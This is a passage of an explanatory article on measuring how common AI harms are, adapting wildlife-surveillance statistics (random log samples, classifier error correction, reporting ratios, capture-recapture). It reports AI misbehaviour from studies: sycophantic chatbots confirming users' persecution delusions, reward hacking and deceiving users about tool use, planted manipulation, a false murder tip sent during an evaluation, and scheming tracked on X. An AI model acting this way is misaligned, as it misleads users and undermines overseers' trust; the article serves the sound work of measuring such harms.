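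Anthropic believes the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The false tip, which no investigator received, probably fell below California's threshold for a mandatory report, so the public learned of it only because Anthropic searched its logs and decided to disclose what it found. Even with the logs, the company did not catch the tip quickly. It has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this kind of behaviour.

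## What do samples of all conversations show that reports do not?

Anthropic found the false murder tip by searching its own logs for problems. A developer can also use its logs to measure how common a harm is, by drawing conversations at random, having a language model classify each one, checking some of the classifications by hand, and calculating the share that are harmful. This is the AI counterpart of active surveillance, but logs are easier to sample evenly than wild boar. A very sick boar may never enter a baited cage, whereas every stored conversation can have the same chance of being sampled. The selection ratio is then 1 by design, and harms count even if nobody noticed them or complained.

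### Claude conversations that could mislead users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations for ones that could disempower the user. The sample came from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

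Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her husband is manipulating her. If Claude agrees without question, her beliefs about her marriage may become less accurate, which Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion. If Claude tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, it may displace her own values (value judgment distortion). If it writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may do something she later regrets (action distortion).

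A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for each distortion, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level:

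| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

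They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot.

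Many of the hallucinations in the incident databases are invented court precedents, but in the Claude sample, outright fabrication was a rare cause of reality distortion. The most common cause was sycophancy, where the model agrees with whatever the user believes. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

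However, the sample can't show how common misuse is, because the screening model also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent. In the databases, by contrast, malicious use contributed to about 40% of the generative AI incidents.

### How far can the ratings be trusted?

To test Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

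An error of one level matters a lot for severe cases because moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of all severe ratings.

The 50 conversations were also unlike ordinary traffic. Users had shared them with Anthropic by rating an answer, and Sharma and colleagues chose extra cases that looked severe. The test therefore gives little information about how often the model flags harmless conversations in the general sample.

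In a separate test on 5,000 conversations with user ratings, the screening model discarded 11.7% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it did the same in general traffic, the combined rate of moderate and severe potential should be about 13% higher than reported. The correction for severe cases alone would probably be smaller, because the screening model discarded fewer of those than of mild ones. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

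### Harmful conversations that users liked

Sharma and colleagues analysed a second dataset of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, all of which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

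This is the best evidence so far that some harms please the people they affect. Even users who seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that the chatbot had actually distorted a user's values or actions, and those signs often included regret. A developer who looked for problems among the thumbs-down ratings would therefore find people who regretted a message more easily than people who had come to believe in a conspiracy.

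The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if users had noticed these distortions and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Users can like these conversations and still rate more of them, because people tend to rate conversations that stand out. Three measurements exist for both general traffic and rated conversations, and they allow a rough estimate of the selection ratio:

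| | General traffic | Rated conversations | Rough selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reality distortion | 1.7% | 5% | 3 |
| Moderate user vulnerability | 1.8% | 4% | 2 |
| Kept by the screening model | 7.35% | 21.6% | 3 |

These ratios are only rough, because Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between rated conversations and the general sample. The general sample is from December 2025, while the first two figures for rated conversations are from November, when the rates had been rising for months. The third figure comes from a test sample that may cover a longer period. None of the three figures measures severe distortion, and the ratio for that could be quite different.

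The ratios show why a high share of thumbs-up does not necessarily mean few complaints. Suppose distorting conversations are three times as likely as others to receive a rating, and 15% of their ratings are negative, compared with 20% for the others. A distorting conversation is then 3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 2.25, times as likely to receive a thumbs-down. Complaints would make distortion look more common than it is, even though users rated these conversations more favourably than others. Without the general sample, a developer could not tell whether the higher rate of rating outweighed the lower share of negative ratings.

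### What other samples have measured

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

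These percentages describe the state of users, not how harmful the answers were. They include someone who writes that he is planning to kill himself, whether ChatGPT gives him a helpline number or helps him with the plan.

OpenAI estimated that an update led to 65% fewer answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. It did not give the rate before or after the update, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

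The rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share among users, even though the message figure also includes implicit signs. If a person sends a hundred messages in a week and mentions suicide in one, the user figure includes that person, but the message figure includes only one of their hundred messages.

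OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new prevalence figure. Google had not published a comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

Anthropic took another sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops heavy users from dominating the result. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Willison (2026). The share was 25% for guidance about relationships and 38% for guidance about spirituality. These are shares of guidance conversations, so sycophantic guidance must occur in a smaller share of all conversations.

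The newest large study from OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), measures what the model did in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model checked ChatGPT's last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools ChatGPT had used. One kind, called calculator hacking, is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, or about 1 in 2,800.

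Williams and colleagues wanted to predict such rates before releasing a model. They took random conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. They compared this method with a standard test, which resembles a collection of reports because it contains only prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the random conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The collection of known failures did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison includes only types of forbidden content, such as sexual material, because the standard test did not cover other misbehaviour.

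The random conversations predicted the size of the rates much less accurately. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the one for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real rate. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. A developer therefore still needs to sample real conversations after release.

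### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

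- It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.
- It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

The classifier flags 1,899 conversations, or 0.19%, and more than half of the flags are false. Reporting 0.19% as the prevalence would give nearly twice the true figure.

If the developer knows how often the classifier is wrong, it can correct the rate. The flagged rate is the sum of true and false flags:

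flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses an equivalent formula. In the example, the formula gives (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which equals the true rate of 0.1%.

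The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. The table shows what the developer would conclude from the same 1,899 flags under different assumptions:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.156% |
| 99.90% | 0.100% |
| 99.85% | 0.044% |
| 99.80% | Below zero |

An error of 0.05 percentage points cuts the estimate by more than half, and an error of 0.1 points makes it impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here, because assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 0.113%.

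People would have to read about 15,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points. Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 400 of the 1,899 flagged conversations, chosen at random, they should find that about 47% are harmful, give or take five percentage points. They could then estimate, without assuming anything about specificity, that between 0.08% and 0.10% of all conversations are both flagged and harmful.

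The reviewers also have to read conversations that the classifier did not flag, because missing even a small share of a very large sample can mean missing many cases. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of discussions between software developers, reports that 4 of 4,800 conversations a model had labelled as non-toxic were toxic, or 0.083%. The same share of 1.5 million conversations would be about 1,250 missed cases, more than all the cases of severe reality distortion that the classifier found in the Claude sample. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the real share could be anywhere from 0.023% to 0.213%.

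A classifier that works for one kind of harm may also fail for another. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a classifier that sorts AI incidents into categories of security risk. The share of its labels that were correct ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. If it put 100 incidents in the worst category and 20 in the best, the worst would have five times as many labels but fewer real cases among them, about 13 compared with about 19.

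The people who check the classifier can also disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Reading more conversations reduces random error but does not resolve disagreement about what should count as harmful.

In the Claude study, Opus rated 1,140 of 110,233 conversations, about 1%, as severe reality distortion. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, false alarms could account for nearly all of these cases. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since summaries of the severe cases describe Claude telling users in capital letters that their theories of persecution were confirmed. But a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. The published confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not rating errors.

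### When the sample contains no cases

As with carcasses, cases can exist even when none are found. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer that finds no cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 harmful ones. If a sample of 1.5 million contains none, the upper limit falls to about 200 a day.

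The limit holds only if the classifier would recognise a case in the sample. Sharma and colleagues found no conversations in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. Taken at face value, this would put the rate below 1 in 500,000. But they had no genuine examples to test that classifier on, and they say they do not treat the result as evidence that the harm does not occur. If the classifier caught only one case in ten, the limit would be ten times as high.

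Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for their search for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, they would need to find no cases in about 100,000 conversations to rule out a rate that high, assuming the search misses nothing.

Measuring a very rare harm takes a far larger sample. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 20%, a developer needs around 100 cases, which means sampling about 100 million conversations. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations in that sample. For harms this rare, complaints from people who were hurt may be a more practical way to find cases than random sampling.

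### What the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the conversations that could have been selected. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API. Someone who wants to hide a conversation may well choose a temporary chat, so the sample could contain too few of the most sensitive conversations.

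People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, and the developer may have no logs of these conversations. Someone who wants help with fraud has a reason to choose a model that nobody can monitor, so even a perfect sample from every large chatbot company could underestimate misuse.

Privacy and staff time limit what reviewers can check. In the main Claude sample, only software processed the conversations, and researchers saw summaries of groups of similar ones. This protects users but prevents the most useful check, which is having a person read a random selection of flagged and unflagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

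Much of the harm also happens outside the conversation. If a chatbot gives a man the wrong dose of a medicine, the log may show the mistake but not whether he took it. If he uses the chatbot to create a fake nude of a colleague, the log does not show her distress. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see a user becoming more dependent over months of short chats that each looked harmless.

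Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements because the companies hold the logs. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, which would let another company apply the same definitions to its own chatbot. Williams and colleagues tested an alternative for outside researchers. They used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of ChatGPT's private logs to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. These predictions were less accurate but still informative.

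## Which wildlife corrections can be applied to AI reports?

Repeating a company's log study requires access to its logs, but some of the wildlife corrections use data that outsiders can collect. Others could help a company learn more from the reports it already receives. Four of the corrections have a counterpart for AI.

| Wildlife correction | AI counterpart | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
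| Putting out decoys or carcasses | Showing consenting test users answers known to be harmful | The share that users notice and report | Anyone who runs the experiment |
| Using negative frog reports to measure effort | Using ordinary complaints, such as outages or wrong answers | Counts of both kinds of complaint | Mostly developers |
| Measuring the selection ratio | Comparing reports with a random log sample from the same period | Reports and logs, judged in the same way | Developers |
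| Catching, marking and recatching animals | Comparing two incident databases | Both lists and the number of incidents on both | Anyone, with some work |

### Showing harmful answers to test users

The crow decoys in Georgia showed what share of dead crows people would report. A researcher could show volunteers harmful chatbot answers and count how many they report. No published experiment appears to have been designed to measure this, but Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, came close to measuring it while testing a tool that warns people about manipulative chatbots.

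In the study, 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 answers. For example, it flattered them or claimed to remember the smell of the bread. Participants could click a flag next to any answer they thought was manipulative.

Of the 150 participants, 80% flagged none of their ten answers. The 30 people in the control group, who received no briefing or warnings, flagged an average of 3.7% of answers, or about 11 of 300. Half of this group chose a hotel the chatbot had promoted, although it cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The lack of flags therefore does not mean the manipulation had no effect.

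At a rate of 3.7%, each flag represents about 27 manipulative answers. The control group was small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 7%, or between 14 and 200 answers for each flag. Some of the planted answers were harmless, because a language model wrote them during the conversation and did not always follow its instructions. Two of the researchers checked 51 planted answers, and each found manipulation in 45 of them. If nobody flagged the harmless ones, the control group flagged about 4.2% of the manipulative ones.

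The flagging rate also depended on the kind of manipulation. Across all groups, participants flagged 14% of the answers in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, but 4% of those with flattery. If a company received equal numbers of flags for both, flattery would be 3.5 times as common. Each kind of manipulation therefore needs its own correction, as urban and rural crows do.

The experiment doesn't separate noticing a problem from reporting it, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives some idea of which matters more. It tested whether shoppers could tell that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Few could, mainly because they hadn't noticed any bias. For this kind of harm, a more prominent report button would probably make little difference.

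The assumption most likely to be wrong is that test users report as often as real users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants had a flag beside every answer, which may have encouraged them to look for problems. But they were not going to pay for the hotel, so they had less reason to complain than a real customer. Their reporting rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of real users.

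A more realistic test could recruit people for a month, tell them that some answers might be deliberately wrong, and leave them to use the chatbot's normal complaint channel. Researchers would correct each wrong answer soon afterwards. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), an interview study with 34 people, did not mention manipulation in its recruitment advertisement and paired each manipulative answer with a neutral one. Both features are worth copying, and the neutral answers would show how often people report harmless ones. If test users reported 4% of harmful answers and 0.2% of harmless ones, the selection ratio would be 20, and researchers would have estimated it without access to logs.

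However, no ethical experiment can include the worst harms, such as a message that encourages a suicidal person to attempt suicide. The answers that Poonsiriwong and colleagues classed as harmful included encouragement to eat high-calorie food on holiday and a suggestion to put clients' names in a presentation. Reporting rates for answers like these give little indication of how often people report dangerous ones.

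### Using ordinary complaints to measure attention

Price and colleagues used reports of frogs that had died of other causes to correct for differences in how many people were reporting. Complaints about outages or wrong answers could do the same for a chatbot, because they also depend on how many people use the product and how willing they are to complain.

Drug-safety researchers make a similar comparison. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports of one side effect with reports of all the others. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) describes a common measure, the reporting odds ratio. Applied to a chatbot, it would be:

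reporting odds ratio = (harm complaints ÷ other complaints for this chatbot) ÷ (harm complaints ÷ other complaints for all other chatbots)

Suppose one chatbot receives 30 complaints about encouraging self-harm and 3,000 other complaints, while its competitors together receive 40 and 8,000. Its ratio of self-harm complaints to other complaints is twice that of its competitors (30 ÷ 3,000 compared with 40 ÷ 8,000). The chatbot may encourage self-harm twice as often, or it may have half as many ordinary faults. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) notes that drug databases cannot provide true incidence rates, and that researchers use such ratios to identify possible problems. Chatbot complaints cannot provide true incidence rates either.

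Developers can use outages to measure changes in users' willingness to complain, because they can find out how many users each outage affected. Reports of frogs that died of other causes are a less reliable guide to people's willingness to report, because nobody knows how many such frogs there were. Suppose an outage in January affects a million people and 2,000 complain, and an outage of the same size in June brings 4,000 complaints. Users have become twice as willing to complain. If complaints about dangerous advice also rose from 50 to 100 while the number of conversations stayed the same, the greater willingness alone could explain the rise.

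No published AI study seems to have used ordinary complaints in this way. The closest attempt, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust the number of deepfake incidents for public attention. It estimated how widely people used the technology by counting the stars that eight popular deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and giving older stars less weight.

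Adjusting for searches is a weaker correction than adjusting for outages because the harm itself can cause people to search. If a wave of deepfake fraud leads people to look up "deepfake", the adjustment removes part of the real increase. Abraham and colleagues concluded that models like theirs are inadequate for determining risk and that experts should interpret the results together with other evidence.

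The weakest assumption, as with media appeals about sick frogs, is that publicity affects both kinds of report equally. News of a lawsuit over a suicide may remind people of a disturbing conversation they had, but it won't make them complain about an outage. Harmful answers would then seem more common than they are.

Complaints that resemble the harm more closely may work better than complaints about outages. To complain about a wrong cooking time, as with a wrong dose of medicine, a user must have noticed an error in an answer, whereas anyone can notice an outage. However, the main advantage of using outages is that the developer knows how many occurred, and it doesn't know how many wrong cooking times its chatbot gave.

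Developers are in the best position to try this correction because they receive both kinds of complaint. The AI Incident Database does not collect reports of outages or harmless mistakes, so outsiders would have to find them elsewhere, such as in public posts.

### Comparing reports with a log sample

Nouvellet and colleagues could estimate the selection ratio for foxes because surveillance changed from passive to active during the epidemic. A developer can estimate the ratio for AI reports without such a change, by drawing a random sample of logs from the weeks in which the reports arrived.

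Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Users report 2% of the harmful conversations and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Chance of a report | 2% | 0.05% |
| Expected reports | 20 | about 500 |

The developer receives about 520 reports, of which 3.8% are true. Anyone who took that share for the prevalence would overestimate it 38-fold. A harmful conversation is 40 times as likely as a harmless one to lead to a report (2% ÷ 0.05%), so z is 40. The formula from the fox example recovers the true prevalence:

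p = q ÷ (q + z(1 − q)) = 0.0385 ÷ (0.0385 + 40 × 0.9615) = 0.1%

If the developer wrongly set z at 20, its estimate would be 0.2%, and at 80 it would be 0.05%. For a rare harm, doubling z halves the estimate, so the estimate can only be as accurate as z.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the 2% or the 0.05%. It can estimate z by drawing 100,000 conversations at random and having reviewers judge both these and the reports. If they find 100 harmful conversations in the sample, and 20 harmful and 500 harmless ones among the reports, then:

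z = (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (100 ÷ 99,900) ≈ 40

The 95% range from chance alone is about 25 to 65. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 true reports, so sampling a million conversations instead of 100,000 would hardly narrow the range. Collecting reports until 200 of them were true would narrow it to about 31 to 51.

A more serious problem is that reviewers may judge reports and logs differently. A complaint often explains what went wrong ("I took the dose it suggested and ended up in hospital"), but a logged conversation has no such explanation. Suppose reviewers recognise all 20 harmful conversations among the reports but only half of those in the random sample. They would find 50 in the sample instead of 100, calculate a z of 80, and conclude that the prevalence was 0.05%.

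To avoid this, the developer can mix reported conversations with random ones and remove the complaints before anyone reads the conversations. However, the result will leave out harms that only the complaint reveals.

No developer appears to have published a selection ratio for complaints. Anthropic's data suggest rough ratios of 2 to 3 for conversations that users rated, but complaints are much rarer than ratings and could have a very different ratio.

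Outsiders can attempt a similar comparison with public collections of chatbot conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares random conversations in two such collections, LMSYS and WildChat, with conversations in which users gave positive or negative feedback. Users' messages in LMSYS were slightly more toxic when the answer had drawn negative feedback, but there was no significant difference in WildChat. The comparison does not give z for harmful answers, because it measures the toxicity of what users wrote. The study also found that some users gave positive feedback to encourage a model to carry out harmful tasks. Such users are unlikely to complain when the model complies, so z for this kind of harm could be below 1.

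### Why not just use the log sample?

Measuring z requires a random log sample, and that sample already shows how common the harm is, so the reports add nothing to the estimate for that month. In the example, the formula returns 0.1% because the developer used that 0.1% to calculate z. The ratio is useful only when the developer applies it to reports that have no matching log sample.

A developer can use the formula to estimate prevalence in the months between log studies. Suppose the developer measures z as 40 in January, and in March 40 of 539 reports (7.4%) are true. If z is still 40, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.2%, twice that of January. Reviewers have to read 539 conversations to find this out, instead of 100,000. If publicity makes people twice as likely to report everything, the estimate doesn't change, because z is the ratio of two probabilities and both have doubled.

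Researchers can also apply the ratio to a similar product, or to a part of the same product that the log study left out. For example, OpenAI's log study excluded business accounts and temporary chats, but people who use those can still complain. Reusing the ratio is riskier when the products attract different users or serve different purposes. Users of a companion chatbot, for instance, may welcome flattery that a programmer would report as a fault.

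Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. They warn that any error in doing so matters more as OpenAI's share of users declines. That share fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025.

Reports can also be divided into finer categories of harm than a log sample can. A sample with 100 harmful conversations of 20 kinds has only about five of each. A chatbot with 50 million conversations a month would receive about 1,000 true reports at the same rates, or about 50 of each kind. But this works only if users are equally likely to report each kind. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants flagged some kinds of manipulation 3.5 times as often as others, so it is safer to use one ratio for different weeks than for different harms.

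An estimated ratio z is no longer valid if the reporting rates for harmful and harmless conversations change by different factors. Suppose the developer adds a report button to every answer. Users now report 4% of harmful conversations instead of 2%, and 0.2% of harmless ones instead of 0.05%, so the true z falls from 40 to 20. The developer receives 40 true reports among about 2,040, or 2.0%. If it still used a z of 40, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.05%. The harm would seem to have halved, although its prevalence had not changed and the number of true reports had doubled.

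The old ratio can also become unusable if a new model's mistakes are harder to notice or a lawsuit draws attention to one kind of harm. A change in what the developer counts as harmful makes it unusable too. AI products change quickly, so ratios may not last long. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers' statistical models for AI agents will always lag behind the technology, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. A ratio measured on short chats may be wrong for an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

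The developer can check an old ratio with a small random sample of logs. If reports and the old z suggest a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 20,000 conversations should contain about 20 harmful ones, and the count would usually fall between 12 and 29. Finding 40 would mean that the old ratio no longer held. This check is worth running after every major release or change to the reporting system. The winter wolf counts in Wisconsin provided the same kind of check on the carcass formula.

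### Comparing two databases

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and later catching another group. If 30% of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about 30% of the whole population. The method is called capture and recapture, and it also works with two lists of the same kind of event:

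N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one database contains 200 AI incidents, another contains 300, and 60 are in both. The second database contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 200 × 300 ÷ 60, or 1,000. Together the databases contain 440 different incidents, so 560 are missing from both.

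The calculation assumes that being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. This is probably false for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, because both consist mostly of news stories, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially.

Suppose again that 1,000 incidents occurred, but newspapers covered only 400 of them. The first database records half of the 400, and the second records three-quarters. They contain 200 and 300 incidents, as before, but now 150 are in both. The estimated total is 200 × 300 ÷ 150, or 400, which leaves out the 600 incidents that no newspaper covered.

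The estimated total can be too low even if the databases use different sources, because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 famous incidents, each with a 90% chance of appearing in each database, and 900 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. Each database would contain about 135 incidents, of which about 83 would be in both. The estimate would be about 219 instead of 1,000.

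Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot cases involving suicide or self-harm shows how large the error could be. They found six individual cases in one database and three in another, but did not publish how many were in both. Even if only one was, the formula would give a total of 18, compared with their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations. Most of those conversations probably led to nothing that a newspaper would report, so the formula could at best estimate the number of newsworthy cases.

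No published study seems to have tried to estimate the total number of AI incidents from the overlap of these databases. Finding the overlap would take some work, because the OECD monitor cannot be downloaded in bulk and gives users at most 100 results at a time. Jiao and colleagues combined incidents involving children from three databases, but they removed the duplicates, which the formula needs, and published only how many incidents they kept from each database.

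Someone would also have to decide which entries describe the same event. If they recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The OECD monitor tends to split one event into several entries, which would also make the estimate too high. Shared news stories lower the estimate, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

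*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes an extreme case of shared sources in plane crash records. The researchers planned to estimate how many accidents were missing from their own dataset and from two global lists of accidents. They abandoned the plan because they had already copied both lists into their dataset, so any overlap would have reflected the copying. They concluded that a more complicated statistical model could not fix this.

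Capture and recapture has worked for AI systems when the two sources missed things for different reasons. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed sessions in which AI agents took between 316 and 353 actions, and kept the true count in a separate ledger. Two logs recorded the actions, but both passed through components that Theodoro shut down at the same time and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. Both logs therefore tended to lose the same actions, much as two databases miss the same incidents when no newspaper covers them.

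When Theodoro estimated the total from these two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates averaged 54 actions too low. Theodoro then compared the logs with a record of the system's final state. That record misses an action if a later one undid or overwrote it, which has little to do with whether the logs were working when the action happened. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would make it 269 of 300.

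An estimate may be wrong without any visible sign. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that could not be seen in the final state. The intervals were hardly wider than before, but they contained the true number only 19% of the time. Theodoro therefore advises checking how each source collects its data.

For AI incidents, a useful second list would have to come from somewhere other than the news, such as insurance claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database from public information and their customers' private records. The private records could include losses that no journalist hears about. Claims would still leave out people without insurance and harms that cost nobody money. Insurers would also need to record the source of each entry, because otherwise nobody could measure the overlap between the public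 and private records.

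## Can reports show whether harm is rising?

Following a trend takes less information than estimating a total, because a constant bias cancels out. Dividing the basic equation for a later period by the same equation for an earlier one shows what a change in reports depends on:

change in true reports = change in exposure × change in prevalence × change in detection and reporting

Suppose true reports of a harm triple from 20 to 60 a year while the number of conversations doubles. If people notice and report the same share of cases in both years, prevalence has risen by half (3 ÷ 2 = 1.5), whether that share is one in ten or one in ten thousand. But if a lawsuit in the news made people 1.5 times as likely to report cases, prevalence has not changed. If it made them twice as likely, prevalence has fallen by a quarter.

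False reports don't cancel out of a comparison between years, even if their number stays the same. If there were 100 false reports each year and true reports tripled from 20 to 60, the total would rise from 120 to 160, an increase of only a third.

The bias can also change when nobody becomes more or less likely to report. Suppose that software developers report 1% of the harms they encounter and other users report 0.01%. If each group encounters 10,000 harms in a year, there are about 101 reports. The next year, developers encounter 20,000 and other users 5,000. Harm has risen by 25%, but the number of reports has roughly doubled, because a larger share of the harm now falls on developers, who are more likely to report it.

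An apparent rise can also depend on whether incidents are counted by the date they were added or the date of the harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. That is a faster pace than the 362 incidents of 2025, but editors may add an incident long after it happened, so clearing a backlog would also raise the count. Counting by the date of the harm can hide a recent rise, because the latest months are always incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues therefore leave a three-month gap before searching a database.

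### Posts about scheming on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to track AI scheming over time using posts on X. Its study, *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases where AI systems covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not want. It also counted cases that showed only disobedience or only deception.

From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm (such as "sabotage", "yikes" or "skynet"), and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to discard only clearly irrelevant posts, reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and screenshots of each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour better explained by scheming, or something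 close to it, than by an ordinary mistake.

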